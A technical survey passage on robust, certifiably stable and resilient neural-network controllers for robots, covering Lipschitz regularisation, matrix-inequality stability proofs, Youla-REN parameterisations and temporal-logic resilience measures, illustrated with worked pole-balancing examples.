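CAPS averages over random neighbouring states, but an attacker looks for the worst one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes the standard model of such an attack, the state-adversarial decision process. The adversary replaces each observed state with another from a permitted set around it, while the true state stays the same. State-adversarial regularisation penalises the largest change in the policy's action distribution over this set. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) computes the penalty with convex relaxations, which bound the network's output over the whole set much as the verifiers do. The authors repeated each experiment at least 15 times and report consistent gains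 over the baseline in some environments, such as a simulated humanoid. Unlike the variance penalty, this one does not model the physics, so it limits how far an attack can change each action but not how the changes add up over a run.

For humanoid robots, several recent methods penalise the gradient of the policy directly. *DAMP* (2026) adds to PPO's loss the average of

‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

over recorded states s and actions a, where π(a|s) is the probability density of choosing action a in state s. Suppose the policy draws a single action from a normal distribution with mean −kx and standard deviation σ_a. The average is then k²/σ_a². With k = 0.7 it is 1.96 for σ_a = 0.5, but only 0.49 for σ_a = 1. A policy can therefore reduce the penalty by exploring more randomly, without making its mean action any smoother. If the deployed robot uses only the mean action, that part of the reduction is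 worthless.

*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work on humanoids used sensitivity limits mainly to suppress oscillation and typically applied the same limit in every direction. A humanoid may need to respond strongly to a change in torso angle but hardly at all to a small change in another reading, and a single limit can't provide both.

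### Hard limits on the Lipschitz constant

Restricting a network's weights can guarantee a low Lipschitz constant everywhere, whereas a penalty encourages one on the training states. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. This limits the Lipschitz constant of each layer, and therefore of the whole network, to 1, provided that the nonlinear units also have constants of at most 1.

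The resulting limit can be far too cautious. If one layer multiplies two signals by 1 and 0.1 and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, both layers have a constant of 1, but together they multiply both signals by 0.1. The network is ten times less sensitive than the limit allows, and may not be sensitive enough to control an unstable system. Other network structures aim for a guaranteed bound that is closer to the network's actual sensitivity. Barbara, Wang and Manchester study policies with such structures for reinforcement learning in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024).

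For imitation learning, Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, work out what a cap α on the Lipschitz constant gains and costs. Let Δ be the largest difference between the imitator's actions and the expert's anywhere in a region, and let ζ be the largest error in the sensor reading. The regret R is the extra cost of the imitator compared with the expert when the sensor is exact. S is the further cost that sensor errors add to the imitator's own cost. If the expert is optimal and the imitator stays close enough to it, then

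R ≤ A·Δ + B·Δ² and S ≤ A′·αζ + B′·(αζ)².

The form is similar because a sensor error of ζ changes the action by at most αζ. (The printed bound on S contains another factor of α, which is probably a misprint because the text describes the bound as linear in α.) The coefficients grow with the size of the region and with 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. They also grow when closed-loop trajectories converge more slowly.

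Lowering α reduces αζ, but once α is below the expert's own constant, α*, the imitator can no longer copy the expert and Δ increases. With limited data, a moderate cap on α can also reduce Δ. If every state lies within a distance h of a recorded one, the error is at most the largest training error plus (α + α*)h. A cap just above α* therefore still lets the imitator copy the expert and keeps the network from varying wildly between recorded states.

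Al Makdah and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle whose expert, an LQR, had a constant of 0.51. The imitator reproduced the expert exactly when its constant was capped at 1. With a cap of 0.1, it followed the path poorly, but sensor errors of up to 0.5 hardly changed its performance, while the same errors made both the expert and the other imitator perform worse. The results were similar for a wheeled robot whose expert had a constant of 16.65, with caps of 50 and 0.5.

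This is good evidence that the cap limits the effect of sensor errors, but a bad policy can also have a low S. A policy that ignores its sensors has S = 0. Operators should therefore care about the total cost under noise, which is at most R + S, because a policy with a low S can still have a large R. The bounds also assume that the imitator is close to a stabilising expert, so they don't cover the pole with a cap below 0.2.

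### Ignoring irrelevant inputs without damping the rest

*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that uniform damping removes responses the robot needs. A robot closing the lid of a coffee machine should ignore a banana on the table but follow the machine if someone moves it. A penalty on the size of J, the policy's Jacobian with respect to the state, weakens both responses. The paper's alternative requires the policy to ignore the same directions at similar states, without penalizing the size of J.

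For each state, the method computes the matrix JᵀJ, whose zero eigenvalues belong to directions that don't affect the action. It then averages this matrix with those of the seven other states in the training batch whose zero-eigenvalue directions best match. With n state variables and m action variables, each matrix has at least n − m zero eigenvalues, but the average has as many only if the same directions have no effect on the action in all eight states. The penalty is therefore the sum of the average's n − m smallest eigenvalues, divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues. During training, the program treats the denominator as a constant.

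Suppose the pole's controller also reads an irrelevant number z and applies u = −0.7x + cz, with c = 0.3 at one state and c = −0.3 at another. The averaged matrix has eigenvalues 0.49 and 0.09, so the penalty is 0.09/0.58 = 0.16. Training reduces the penalty by making the response to z consistent across states, which here means moving both values of c towards zero, and it can leave the useful gain of 0.7 unchanged. A penalty on the size of J would also pull 0.7 towards zero. If c = 0.3 at every state, the penalty is zero even though the controller still responds to z, so the data has to correct consistent errors of this kind.

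In simulations of a point that had to reach a goal, the error of ordinary imitation rose from 0.5 to 7.4 as irrelevant inputs increased the number of state variables from 8 to 32. With inner-product regularisation, the error rose from 0.2 to 0.9. Two penalties on the size of J did worse than ordinary imitation throughout. In a drone-landing test, irrelevant inputs were correlated with the landing point during training but not afterwards. Inner-product regularisation raised the success rate from 77% to 88% for a simple network and from 59% to 77% for a diffusion policy.

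Christie and colleagues also trained diffusion policies for a real robot arm on three tasks, with 20 trials per task and condition. When the policy also received the positions of an apple, an orange and a banana, the average success rate was 57% with the penalty and 18% without it. Without these inputs, the rates were 75% with the penalty and 73% without it, so the penalty did not reduce normal performance. The policy's response to the fruit fell by 15% to 19%, while its response to the task-relevant objects stayed within 13% of the original. A penalty on the size of J lowered the success rate to 25% even without the fruit inputs.

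That comparison is somewhat unfair to the older penalties. In the point simulations, Christie and colleagues chose the penalty weights from a sweep in which larger weights always gave larger errors. Ordinary imitation, which is the same method with a weight of zero, had lower error than the chosen weights, so a weaker penalty would presumably have come closer to its error. The humanoid work also uses these penalties in reinforcement learning, where a policy too smooth to keep the robot upright loses reward. Imitation doesn't correct for excessive smoothness in this way, because its loss compares actions only at recorded states.

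The tests with added sensor noise were less favourable. In the coffee-machine task, with random errors of 1 millimetre in the observed positions, the arm succeeded in 50% of trials with inner-product regularisation, 40% with the penalty on the size of J and 20% with neither. At 2 millimetres, both penalised policies failed every time. Each figure comes from ten trials, and the experimenters did not push the arm or measure how quickly it returned to its path. The new penalty also made training 5 to 6.5 times slower with 16 state variables. The slowdown grows with the number of variables, so Christie and colleagues have not yet tried the penalty on policies that work from camera images.

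## Controllers that are stable by construction or by projection

A cap on a network's Lipschitz constant holds for every input, but it is not enough to prove that a closed loop is stable. A stability proof has to combine bounds on the network with a model of the system's physics. Training can either correct the controller whenever the proof fails or search only among controllers for which the proof always holds.

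### Replacing each neuron with an inequality

In the early 2000s, the Colorado State group proved stability by replacing a network's nonlinear units with uncertainties of bounded size. Quadratic constraints are now a common form of this idea. A tanh unit with input v has an output w between 0 and v, so it satisfies w(v − w) ≥ 0, as does a ReLU unit.

Suppose the pole's controller has a linear term and one neuron, u = −0.4x − 0.9 tanh x. With w = tanh x, the closed loop is x_next = 0.8x − 0.9w. Squaring and rearranging gives

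x_next² = 0.64x² − 0.63w² − 1.44·w(x − w).

The last two terms are never positive, so V = x² falls to at most 64% of its previous value at every step. The proof covers every tilt without samples or boxes.

For a larger network, the factor 1.44 becomes a list of multipliers, one for each neuron, and V becomes xᵀPx for some matrix P. The proof succeeds if a matrix that combines the weights, P and the multipliers has no positive eigenvalue. For fixed weights, this matrix is linear in P and the multipliers, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation, either finds suitable values of P and the multipliers or shows that none exist.

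The method can reject stable controllers because it keeps only the inequality for each neuron. For example, the controller u = −0.7x + 2 tanh x − 2 tanh x simplifies to u = −0.7x, which halves the tilt. But the constraints apply to each neuron separately, so they allow the first to output x while the second outputs 0. The closed loop would then be x_next = 2.5x, which is unstable, so the proof fails.

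### Returning to the certified set after each update

After each reinforcement learning step, a semidefinite program moves the weights to the nearest point it can certify. It must solve for the weights and P together, which is difficult because the inequality contains their products. For the pole with u = −kx and V = px², for example, the condition p(1.2 − k)² < p multiplies p by k. Substituting y = 1/p and n = ky gives |1.2y − n| < y, where both unknowns appear linearly. The gain is then k = n/y.

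*Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) uses a matrix version of this substitution. For linear systems, this version excludes no controller that satisfied the original inequality. Every controller in the training run comes with a proof of stability, and training doesn't require a stabilising controller to start from.

The guarantee may still allow slow convergence. In a test on a simulated pendulum, the bound on the error had to shrink by only 0.1% every 0.02 seconds. At that rate the bound takes about 60 seconds to fall to 5% of its starting value, while training runs lasted at most 4 seconds. A second test required a faster rate and replaced the pendulum's equations in the projection with a neural network fitted to data from the pendulum. The resulting controller brought the original pendulum upright from all 49 starting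 states tested, although the proof covers only the fitted model.

### A certified disk margin

A controller can stabilize the model it was designed for and still fail after a tiny change in the actuator, as Doyle's example shows. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler therefore certify a stability margin during training (*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, 2024). The two classical margins measure how much the control input can change before the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the limit on changes in the input's strength, and the phase margin is the limit on how far an oscillation in the input can lag, in degrees of a cycle. A loop can have large gain and phase margins and still become unstable when gain and phase change slightly at the same time.

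The disk margin covers simultaneous changes. It multiplies the control input by a complex number f, whose length is the change in gain and whose angle is the change in phase. A loop has the disk margin D(α, σ) if it stays stable for every

f = (1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ) with |δ| < α.

A larger α means a larger disk, and σ shifts the balance between increases and decreases in gain. Junnarkar and colleagues required α = 0.353 with σ = 0. The loop then tolerates any gain between 0.70 and 1.43 times the nominal value, or a phase shift of up to 20°. It also tolerates combinations, such as a 20% increase in gain together with a 17° phase shift.

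They include this requirement in the proof by treating δ as an unknown block whose output has at most α² times the energy of its input. This bound is another quadratic constraint, so one matrix inequality covers both the neurons and the uncertainty. The block may be nonlinear or change over time, which makes the requirement stricter than the classical one. After each reinforcement learning step, the program checks whether the new weights already have the margin. It solves the projection problem, which takes more computation, only if they don't.

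The test system was a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod, with a sensor that measured the position of the rod's tip. The maximum reward was 4,000. Over three training runs each, two kinds of unconstrained network reached about 3,000, the network with the certified margin about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same margin about 1,500. Requiring the margin lowered the network's reward by about a quarter, but the network still closed about half of the gap between the linear controller and the unconstrained networks.

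Part of that quarter may come from harder optimisation, since the certified network needed half the learning rate of the others to train stably. It's also unclear how much extra robustness came with the lost reward, because the paper gives no margins for the unconstrained networks and doesn't test any controller with a changed actuator. The certificate applies to a simplified model with a rigid rod, while training used a flexible rod. The simulation also capped the force at 20 newtons, so a command above about 29 newtons loses more than 30% of its strength, which is outside the certified range.

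### Projecting the action

Projecting the weights restricts the controller at all states, whereas an action filter, like the one for the pole in the second section, changes only the current action. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, extend such a filter to uncertain systems and make it the last layer of the network. They first use a matrix inequality to find a function V and a linear controller that lowers V under every permitted disturbance. At each state, the last layer replaces the network's proposed action with the nearest one that guarantees the required decrease in V. Such an action always exists because the linear controller's action meets this requirement.

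Suppose a disturbance of up to 0.2|x| acts on the pole, and |x| must fall by at least 10% per step. The filter then allows every force between −0.5x and −1.9x. The midpoint is −1.2x, the stiff controller, which resists the disturbance best but has an average cost of 15.4 under ordinary noise. A network trained for the lowest cost outputs about −0.49x, which the filter changes to −0.5x, and the cost stays at 6.86. So a controller can have a worst-case guarantee without being the best controller in the worst case. Donti and colleagues report better average performance than existing robust controllers, and better worst-case stability than ordinary deep reinforcement learning.

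The filter can also slow learning. Wherever it replaces −0.3x with −0.5x, a slightly different proposal leads to the same action and the same reward, so the network gets no training signal from the reward.

### The Youla parameterisation

Projection would be unnecessary if the training program could search directly through the stabilising controllers. For linear systems, Dante Youla and Vladimír Kučera found a way to describe all of them in the 1970s. It starts from a single stabilising controller:

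1. Choose a base controller that stabilises the system. For the pole, u = −0.3x gives x_next = 0.9x + w.
2. Use the model to predict the next measurement, here 1.2x + u.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual measurement. The difference ỹ is the surprise, which control engineers call the innovation. For the pole, it equals the latest push w.
4. Feed ỹ to a stable system Q and add its output to the control input, so that u = −0.3x + Q(ỹ).

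Q affects the tilt but not the surprise, because the prediction already includes Q's action. Adding Q therefore creates no new feedback loop, and every stable Q gives a stable closed loop. With Q(ỹ) = −0.9ỹ, if a push tilts the pole by 1, the tilt disappears in one step, as it does under the stiff controller. With Q(ỹ) = 5ỹ, the tilt jumps from 1 to 5.9 and then shrinks by 10% per step. Training still has to find a good Q, because a stable loop can still amplify a push.

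The family also includes every stabilising controller. For any such controller K, let Q simulate the model under K, driven by the surprises, and output K's action minus the base controller's. This Q is stable because K stabilises the model, and adding its output to the base controller's action reproduces K exactly. For the lowest-cost controller, u = −0.49x, Q's output depends on a weighted sum of past surprises, with the weight multiplied by 0.71 for each step back in time.

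If the sensors don't measure the whole state, an observer such as a Kalman filter makes the prediction. *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (Wang, Barbara and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to nonlinear controllers of linear systems. If Q is contracting and Lipschitz, so is the closed loop, and every closed loop with these properties corresponds to such a Q.

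### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Even a linear system can need a nonlinear controller. *Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) balanced a simulated cart-pole while penalizing forces above a limit. A nonlinear Q outperformed a linear one by 11.5%. Both used large forces far from the target, but the nonlinear Q soon brought the force back within the limit.

Their Q is a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), a linear system with an internal state q and a layer of neurons σ. Leaving out constant biases, its equations are

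q_next = Aq + B₁w + B₂ỹ,

w = σ(C₁q + D₁₁w + D₁₂ỹ),

output = C₂q + D₂₁w + D₂₂ỹ.

The neurons' output w appears on both sides of the second equation, so the layer has to solve for an equilibrium value of w. Ordinary feedforward and recurrent networks are special cases. A REN contracts if its matrices satisfy a linear matrix inequality based on quadratic constraints for the neurons. The program computes the matrices from unconstrained parameters, using formulas that ensure the inequality always holds, so it doesn't need projection. Such formulas can use the fact that XᵀX + εI has only positive eigenvalues for any matrix X and any positive ε. This fact plays the same role as the tanh in k = 1.2 − 0.5 tanh θ, the earlier formula for stable gains.

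Training therefore doesn't require solving a semidefinite program. Wang and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds per epoch with 20 neurons and 0.18 with 140, compared with 0.64 and 36.8 seconds for an earlier projection method. The projection code was partly in Python and theirs was in Julia, which may explain some of the gap, but the projection method's time also grew 57-fold between the two sizes, while theirs grew sixfold. On a linearised cart-pole, their controller reached the lowest cost in the fewest epochs. It could also be trained by random search, which changes the weights at random and compares the costs, because every change still gave a stable controller.

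A contracting closed loop may not converge to the intended target. If Q outputs a constant 0.1, the pole in the example comes to rest at a tilt of 1. When Wang and Manchester penalised only control effort, their cart-pole stayed stable but could settle slowly at a point other than the target. The networks with certified disk margins have no biases, so their resting point cannot shift in this way.

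### When the model is wrong

If the model is exact, a complete family includes the best stabilising controller, so it seems to remove the trade-off between stability and nominal performance. If the pole's motor instead delivers twice the commanded force, the prediction error ỹ depends on u and therefore contains part of Q's own output, which creates a feedback loop. With Q(ỹ) = −0.9ỹ, the tilt changes sign and grows by 20% at each step.

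The small-gain theorem gives a safe limit for Q. If the path from Q's output to the surprise amplifies signals by at most g, the loop is stable for any contracting Q with a Lipschitz constant below 1/g. (For a system with memory, this constant compares changes in whole signals.) With the double-strength motor, g is 1.375 and the limit is 0.73. The lowest-cost controller needs a Q with a constant of 0.65, so the restricted family still includes it. If the motor delivers 2.5 times the commanded force, the limit falls to 0.44 and excludes that controller, even though it is stable up to 4.5 times the commanded force. The restricted family therefore omits some stabilizing controllers, and the restriction can raise the nominal cost.

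A controller that reacts to surprises can still make much stronger corrections than one that reacts to the state. Wang and Manchester let the mass of the cart-pole's pole vary between 0.2 and 2 kilograms. The small-gain limit was about 60 for a Q that took the surprise as input and about 6 for a network that took the state. Their REN's cost was 0.55% above that of optimal controllers designed for the exact mass of each pole. In the same Youla structure, an LSTM (a popular recurrent network) was 7.7% above the optimum and a simpler recurrent network 9.3%. For starting positions outside the training range, the LSTM's gap rose to 16.1% and the simpler network's to 12.6%, while the REN stayed close to the optimum.

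The small-gain limit is conservative partly because it is the same for all frequencies. In the pole example, the excluded Q reacts mainly to slow changes, while the wrong model amplifies mainly fast ones. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore put a filter in front of Q that varies the limit with frequency. They tested it on a linearised cart-pole whose pole mass could lie between 0.14 and 0.35 kilograms. Their controller's cost was very close to that of time-invariant LQG controllers that knew the mass. It performed worse without the filter, and much worse with a linear Q or with a network that took the measurements as input instead of the surprises.

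Barbara and colleagues also tested an LSTM that added its output to the same base controller, with no limit on its gain. It did well for most masses, but with a light pole the closed loop became unstable in tests that ran longer than the training runs. Training ordinary networks without a base controller often failed to produce a stabilising policy.

### Nonlinear systems with incomplete measurements

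For nonlinear systems, which controllers the family contains depends on the measurements and the kind of stability required. The table summarises the results that Barbara and colleagues prove or collect. These results assume an exact model, a suitable base controller and, where the state is not fully measured, a contracting observer. Finite-gain stability means that the total size of the response is at most a fixed multiple of the total size of the disturbance, plus a term that depends on the starting state.

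| System | Measurements | Property | Does every suitable Q give this property? | Does the family contain every controller with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Partial | Contraction and a finite Lipschitz constant | Yes | Yes |
| Nonlinear | Full state | Contraction and a finite Lipschitz constant | Yes | Yes |
| Nonlinear | Partial | Finite-gain stability | Yes | Yes |
| Nonlinear | Partial | Contraction and a finite Lipschitz constant | No | Yes, for a common type of observer |

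Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate also used RENs to develop related families of controllers in three papers between 2022 and 2025. According to Barbara and colleagues, the first two papers require measurements of the full state. The third allows partial measurements, but its finite-gain results apply only to systems that are already stable, and its contraction results assume that the disturbances can be measured.

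Barbara and colleagues explain the "No" in the last row with a one-variable example, x_next = 0.5|x| + u + w. The system is stable without control, and the observer predicts with the same equation but without w. Q is min(2.5 − 5ỹ, 0), where ỹ is the prediction error. Without a disturbance, all runs converge. With a constant disturbance of 2, a run that starts at x = 0 with an estimate of −1 settles at about −1.44, while a run that starts at x = −1 with an estimate of 0 keeps cycling through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. This happens because the term |x| makes the prediction error depend on the system's state, so when Q changes the state, it also influences its own input.

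The surprises stay bounded, however. In this example, the observer's error shrinks by at least half at each step before the disturbance adds 2, so in the long run it cannot exceed 4. Barbara and colleagues prove in general that the disturbed run stays in a tube around the undisturbed one, whose width is proportional to the largest disturbance. When the disturbance ends, the two runs converge again. This is as useful as contraction for a single push, but two runs may never converge under a sustained force.

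A nonlinear system also needs a base controller and an observer that work together. For linear systems, engineers can design the two separately. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for nonlinear systems. It assumes that the system contracts when the controller reads the true state, that the observer contracts and matches the model, and that the controller's and the system's responses have finite Lipschitz constants. The combined loop then converges exponentially to its target from every starting state.

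Their bound also shows how much an initial estimation error can disturb the system. Suppose the controlled system contracts at rate 1 and the product of the two Lipschitz constants is 5. An estimation error of 1 then moves the state by at most 1.84 if the observer contracts at rate 1, and by at most 0.79 if it contracts at rate 4. However, the tube result requires the base loop to be contracting, and the combined loop need not be. The theorem therefore makes a stable starting point easier to design, but does not guarantee that Barbara and colleagues could use it.

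### A network large enough for the best Q

Wang and colleagues prove that a large enough REN can approximate any contracting Q with a finite Lipschitz constant to any accuracy, as long as the surprises stay within a fixed range. With the pole's base controller, an error of at most ε in Q's output changes the tilt by at most 10ε. The theorem doesn't specify how large the REN must be. Wang and Manchester used about 255,000 parameters for a cart-pole with four state variables, while Wang and colleagues used only 10 internal states and 20 neurons. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the best weights. The system would stay stable throughout the search but could still end up with a poor Q.

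A stability condition that rejects too many networks would also make Q less flexible. *Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) derives less restrictive matrix inequalities for recurrent networks. Many earlier conditions use only the fact that a neuron's output changes no faster than its input. The new inequalities also use the fact that the output of a tanh or ReLU neuron never falls when its input rises. For a single neuron whose state x changes at the rate −x + tanh(Wx), the older kind of condition requires W to lie between −1 and 1. With the second fact, any W below 1 works, including −5, because a negative W only pulls the state back faster.

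Gokhale and colleagues also give formulas that turn unconstrained parameters into weight matrices satisfying their continuous-time condition for such neurons, and these formulas can produce every matrix that satisfies it. RENs already use both facts about the neurons, so the gain over a REN may be smaller than this example suggests. The paper applies its results to image classification and to an integral controller for a learned model of two water tanks. It does not test a Youla controller, so any benefit for recovery is still unmeasured.

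### The best controller may be fragile

A complete family also contains controllers that are stable only if the model is almost exact. Barbara and colleagues trained a Youla-REN on a discretised version of Doyle's system, starting from a deliberately detuned LQG controller. In ten training runs, it converged smoothly to nearly the optimal cost. RENs that took the measurement as input instead of the surprise never got close to that cost. Some of them looked stable over the 100-second training horizon but became unstable in longer tests.

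Coming close to the optimum may not be an advantage here, because by Doyle's formula the exact continuous-time optimum for the same cost and noise settings becomes unstable if the actuator delivers about 0.003% too much force. Discretisation changes this figure, and Venkataraman and Seiler found that a controller slightly above the optimal cost may have a better margin. Barbara and colleagues do not report the trained controllers' margins. A complete family can remove the performance loss from requiring stability for the exact model, but not the loss from requiring a wider margin, such as the disk margin on the flexible rod.

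The guarantee also doesn't cover limits on the motor's force. The cart-pole experiments with force limits treated them as penalties in the cost, so the controller could exceed them. With a hard limit, no Q can bring the pole back from a large enough tilt.

### Mixing a learned policy with a known controller

Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019) propose a simpler method in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*. It takes a weighted average of the actions of a learned policy and a known controller, the control prior:

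u = (u_learned + λ·u_prior) / (1 + λ).

A larger λ makes training runs vary less but biases the result towards the prior. If the prior has a stability guarantee, mixing approximately preserves it. The method works without an observer or a trainable stable system.

For the pole with the prior u = −0.7x and λ = 4, the closed loop is x_next = 0.64x + 0.2·u_learned. If the learned force never exceeds 1, the pole eventually stays within 0.56 of upright. With λ = 1, this limit rises to 3.3. With λ below 0.4, the prior's share of the force is too small to guarantee any limit. Even with λ = 4, the learned policy may hold the pole away from upright indefinitely. A Youla controller without biases returns the pole to upright, because its correction fades once the surprises stop.

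Mixing doesn't necessarily exclude the best controller either. With λ = 4, the learned policy u = 0.36x combines with the prior to give the lowest-cost controller, u = −0.49x. But a learned policy of u = 2.8x would cancel the prior and let the pole fall. The guarantee therefore depends on limiting the learned action. A tighter limit brings the pole closer to upright but leaves the learner less room to improve on the prior.

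## Resilience as a training objective

A stability proof alone does not establish how quickly a system recovers or how strong a disturbance it can withstand. Some researchers therefore make recovery the goal, which they usually call resilience. They define resilience differently, so a controller that is resilient by one definition may not be by another.

### Returning in time and staying there

*An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines resilience as recovering quickly from a violation and then avoiding a new one for a long time. In one of its examples, a car should stay in its lane, but traffic may sometimes force it out. Requiring the car never to leave the lane is therefore too strict, while requiring only that it eventually return is too weak, because it could leave again at once.

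Their definition starts with a condition φ, such as "the pole's tilt is at most 0.1", a deadline α for recovery and a minimum time β for which φ must then hold. In signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on signals over time, the definition is

¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ.

In words, φ is false until some moment within the next α steps, and from then on it is true for β steps. Chen and colleagues call the two parts recoverability and durability. They also grade each signal with a pair of numbers,

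(α − t_rec, t_dur − β),

where t_rec is the number of steps until φ first holds and t_dur is the number of steps for which it then keeps holding. The first number shows how early the system recovered, and the second how much longer than required it stayed well.

Two controllers for the one-number pole each start at a tilt of 1 and are recorded for 20 steps, with α = 5 and β = 10. At each step, the steady controller halves the tilt, while the uneven controller multiplies tilts above 0.1 by 0.05 and smaller ones by 0.95. Under the steady controller, the tilt falls to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and then 0.0625, so t_rec = 4, t_dur = 16 and the pair is (1, 6). Under the uneven controller, the tilt is 0.05 after one step and keeps shrinking, so the pair is (4, 9), which is better in both numbers.

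If a constant force adds 0.01 to the tilt at each step, the steady controller still scores (1, 6). The uneven controller brings the tilt down to 0.06, but the force slowly pushes it back up to 0.102 at step 8. Since φ held for only seven steps, the uneven controller's score is now (4, −3).

The usual rule for comparing pairs ranks neither (4, −3) nor (1, 6) above the other, because the uneven controller still returns three steps sooner. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the signs first, which show whether a signal meets each requirement, and this ranks (1, 6) higher. They compare the sizes only if both pairs have the same balance of positive and negative signs. A pair then ranks higher if it is at least as good in both numbers and better in one, so (2, 5) and (3, 3) are tied.

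The formula covers only the first recovery. To judge a whole run, one can apply it at every step and take the worst result.

### The largest disturbance a system tolerates

*Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani, 2024) defines resilience as the strength of disturbance that a system can tolerate. For a starting state x₀ and a specification, it is the largest ε for which every run from x₀ meets the specification when the disturbance at each step has size at most ε. If the run without disturbance fails, the resilience is zero.

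If the specification is the formula from the previous example, the steady controller tolerates any sequence of disturbances up to about 0.035, four times the limit for the uneven controller. But the steady controller scored worse on both other measures in the undisturbed run.

| Controller | Pair without disturbance | Pair under a constant force of 0.01 | Largest tolerated disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
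| Uneven | (4, 9) | (4, −3) | 0.0085 |
| Steady | (1, 6) | (1, 6) | 0.035 |

The rankings differ because the pair describes one recorded signal, while the tolerated disturbance describes all the signals the closed loop could produce. An engineer who tests only one push would choose the uneven controller.

Saoud and colleagues distinguish this measure from the robustness of a signal, an older notion in temporal logic. Robustness measures how far a finished trajectory could shift before it violated the specification, not how the system reacts to a disturbance. For example, if a pole rests upright and must stay within 0.1, its robustness is 0.1 under every controller. But over a long run, the halving loop tolerates disturbances of up to 0.05, while a loop that removes only a tenth of the tilt per step tolerates up to 0.01.

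If a system must meet two requirements, its resilience is the lower of its resilience values for each one. If meeting either one is enough, its resilience can be higher than either value, because it can meet one requirement under some disturbances and the other under the rest. Saoud and colleagues give an example in which the state must land in one of two adjacent boxes. Without a disturbance, it lands exactly on their shared border, so the resilience is zero for each box alone but 0.5 for the two together.

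For linear systems, Saoud and colleagues calculate the resilience value exactly when the specification requires the state to be in a given set at a given time or to stay in a set for a given time. For nonlinear systems, they calculate a lower bound, which is safe to use because the system tolerates at least that much disturbance. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026) derive lower bounds for systems in continuous time (*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*). They first bound how far a disturbance of size ε can move the trajectory, then look for the largest ε at which the specification still holds. If a state x changes at the rate −0.5x + w, where w is the disturbance, the displacement after time t is at most 2ε(1 − e^(−0.5t)), so it never exceeds 2ε.

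### Relaxing a requirement that costs too much

In machine learning, "resilience" can also describe the training problem. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, let the training program loosen a requirement if meeting it in full would reduce performance too much. The engineer chooses a penalty h(s) for loosening a limit by s, and the program minimises the ordinary loss plus h(s). It stops loosening the limit when a little more slack would raise the penalty as much as it would lower the ordinary loss. At that point, the slope of h equals the Lagrange multiplier.

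In the pole example, the requirement a ≤ 0.5 raised the average cost from 6.86 to 7.87. If h(s) = 25s², training settles at a ≈ 0.60 and an average cost of 7.17, and the pole needs six steps to recover instead of five. With a single requirement, this h gives exactly the same result as a squared penalty with weight 25, so the method has no advantage. It is more useful when there are many requirements and nobody knows in advance which ones will raise the average cost most, because it loosens those the most.

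Here the pole returns more slowly and a constant force tilts it further, so the closed loop does not become more resilient in either of the other senses.

### From measures to objectives

Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2022) turn recoverability and durability into a control objective in *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their method, ResilienC, is a predictive controller for linear systems. At each step, it finds all the input sequences whose pair of recoverability and durability values no other sequence beats, uses a selection rule to pick one, and applies that sequence's first input. The search is a series of mixed-integer linear programs, the type of problem that Dai and colleagues solved to verify their networks.

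Several sequences can be best because the two goals often conflict. A car that steers back into its lane aggressively returns sooner but may overshoot and leave on the other side, while one that steers back cautiously takes longer to return but then stays in the lane. ResilienC treats both cars as equally resilient unless the selection rule prioritizes one goal.

ResilienC calculates each input by optimisation, so it has no network to train. Training a network on its objective by gradient descent would be hard, because both numbers in the objective count whole steps. A small change in the weights usually changes neither number, so the gradient is zero. Reinforcement learning could use the pair as a reward, since it doesn't need the reward's gradient. Alternatively, a network could be trained to imitate ResilienC, as Xie and colleagues trained one to imitate a predictive controller.

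Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, choose the controller's parameters and the disturbance bound ε together, making ε as large as possible while every run with disturbances up to ε still meets the specification. For a linear system with a linear controller, they replace the condition on every run with a finite list of polynomial constraints, which gives an exact answer.

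Suppose the pole starts at a tilt of 1 and must be within 0.1 from step 5 onwards. The most resilient controller is the stiff one, u = −1.2x, which tolerates disturbances up to 0.1. No controller can do better, because the latest disturbance tilts the pole before any controller can react. But under ordinary noise, the stiff controller's control cost is 15.4 per step, compared with a minimum of 6.86. An objective that rewards only resilience ignores this cost, as does one that rewards only the size of the region of attraction. If the motor's force cannot exceed 1, the gain can be at most 1, and the tolerated disturbance falls to about 0.08.

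The exact method leaves out such limits. For nonlinear systems, limited inputs and more general specifications, Ait Si and colleagues draw random disturbance sequences, scale them all by ε, and look for the controller that succeeds in every sampled run at the largest ε. The resulting guarantee is only probabilistic, and random sequences can be much milder than the worst one. In a loop that removes a tenth of the tilt per step, a constant disturbance of ε eventually tilts the pole by 10ε. Disturbances drawn uniformly between −ε and ε produce tilts with a standard deviation of only 1.3ε, so sampling may greatly overestimate the true tolerance.

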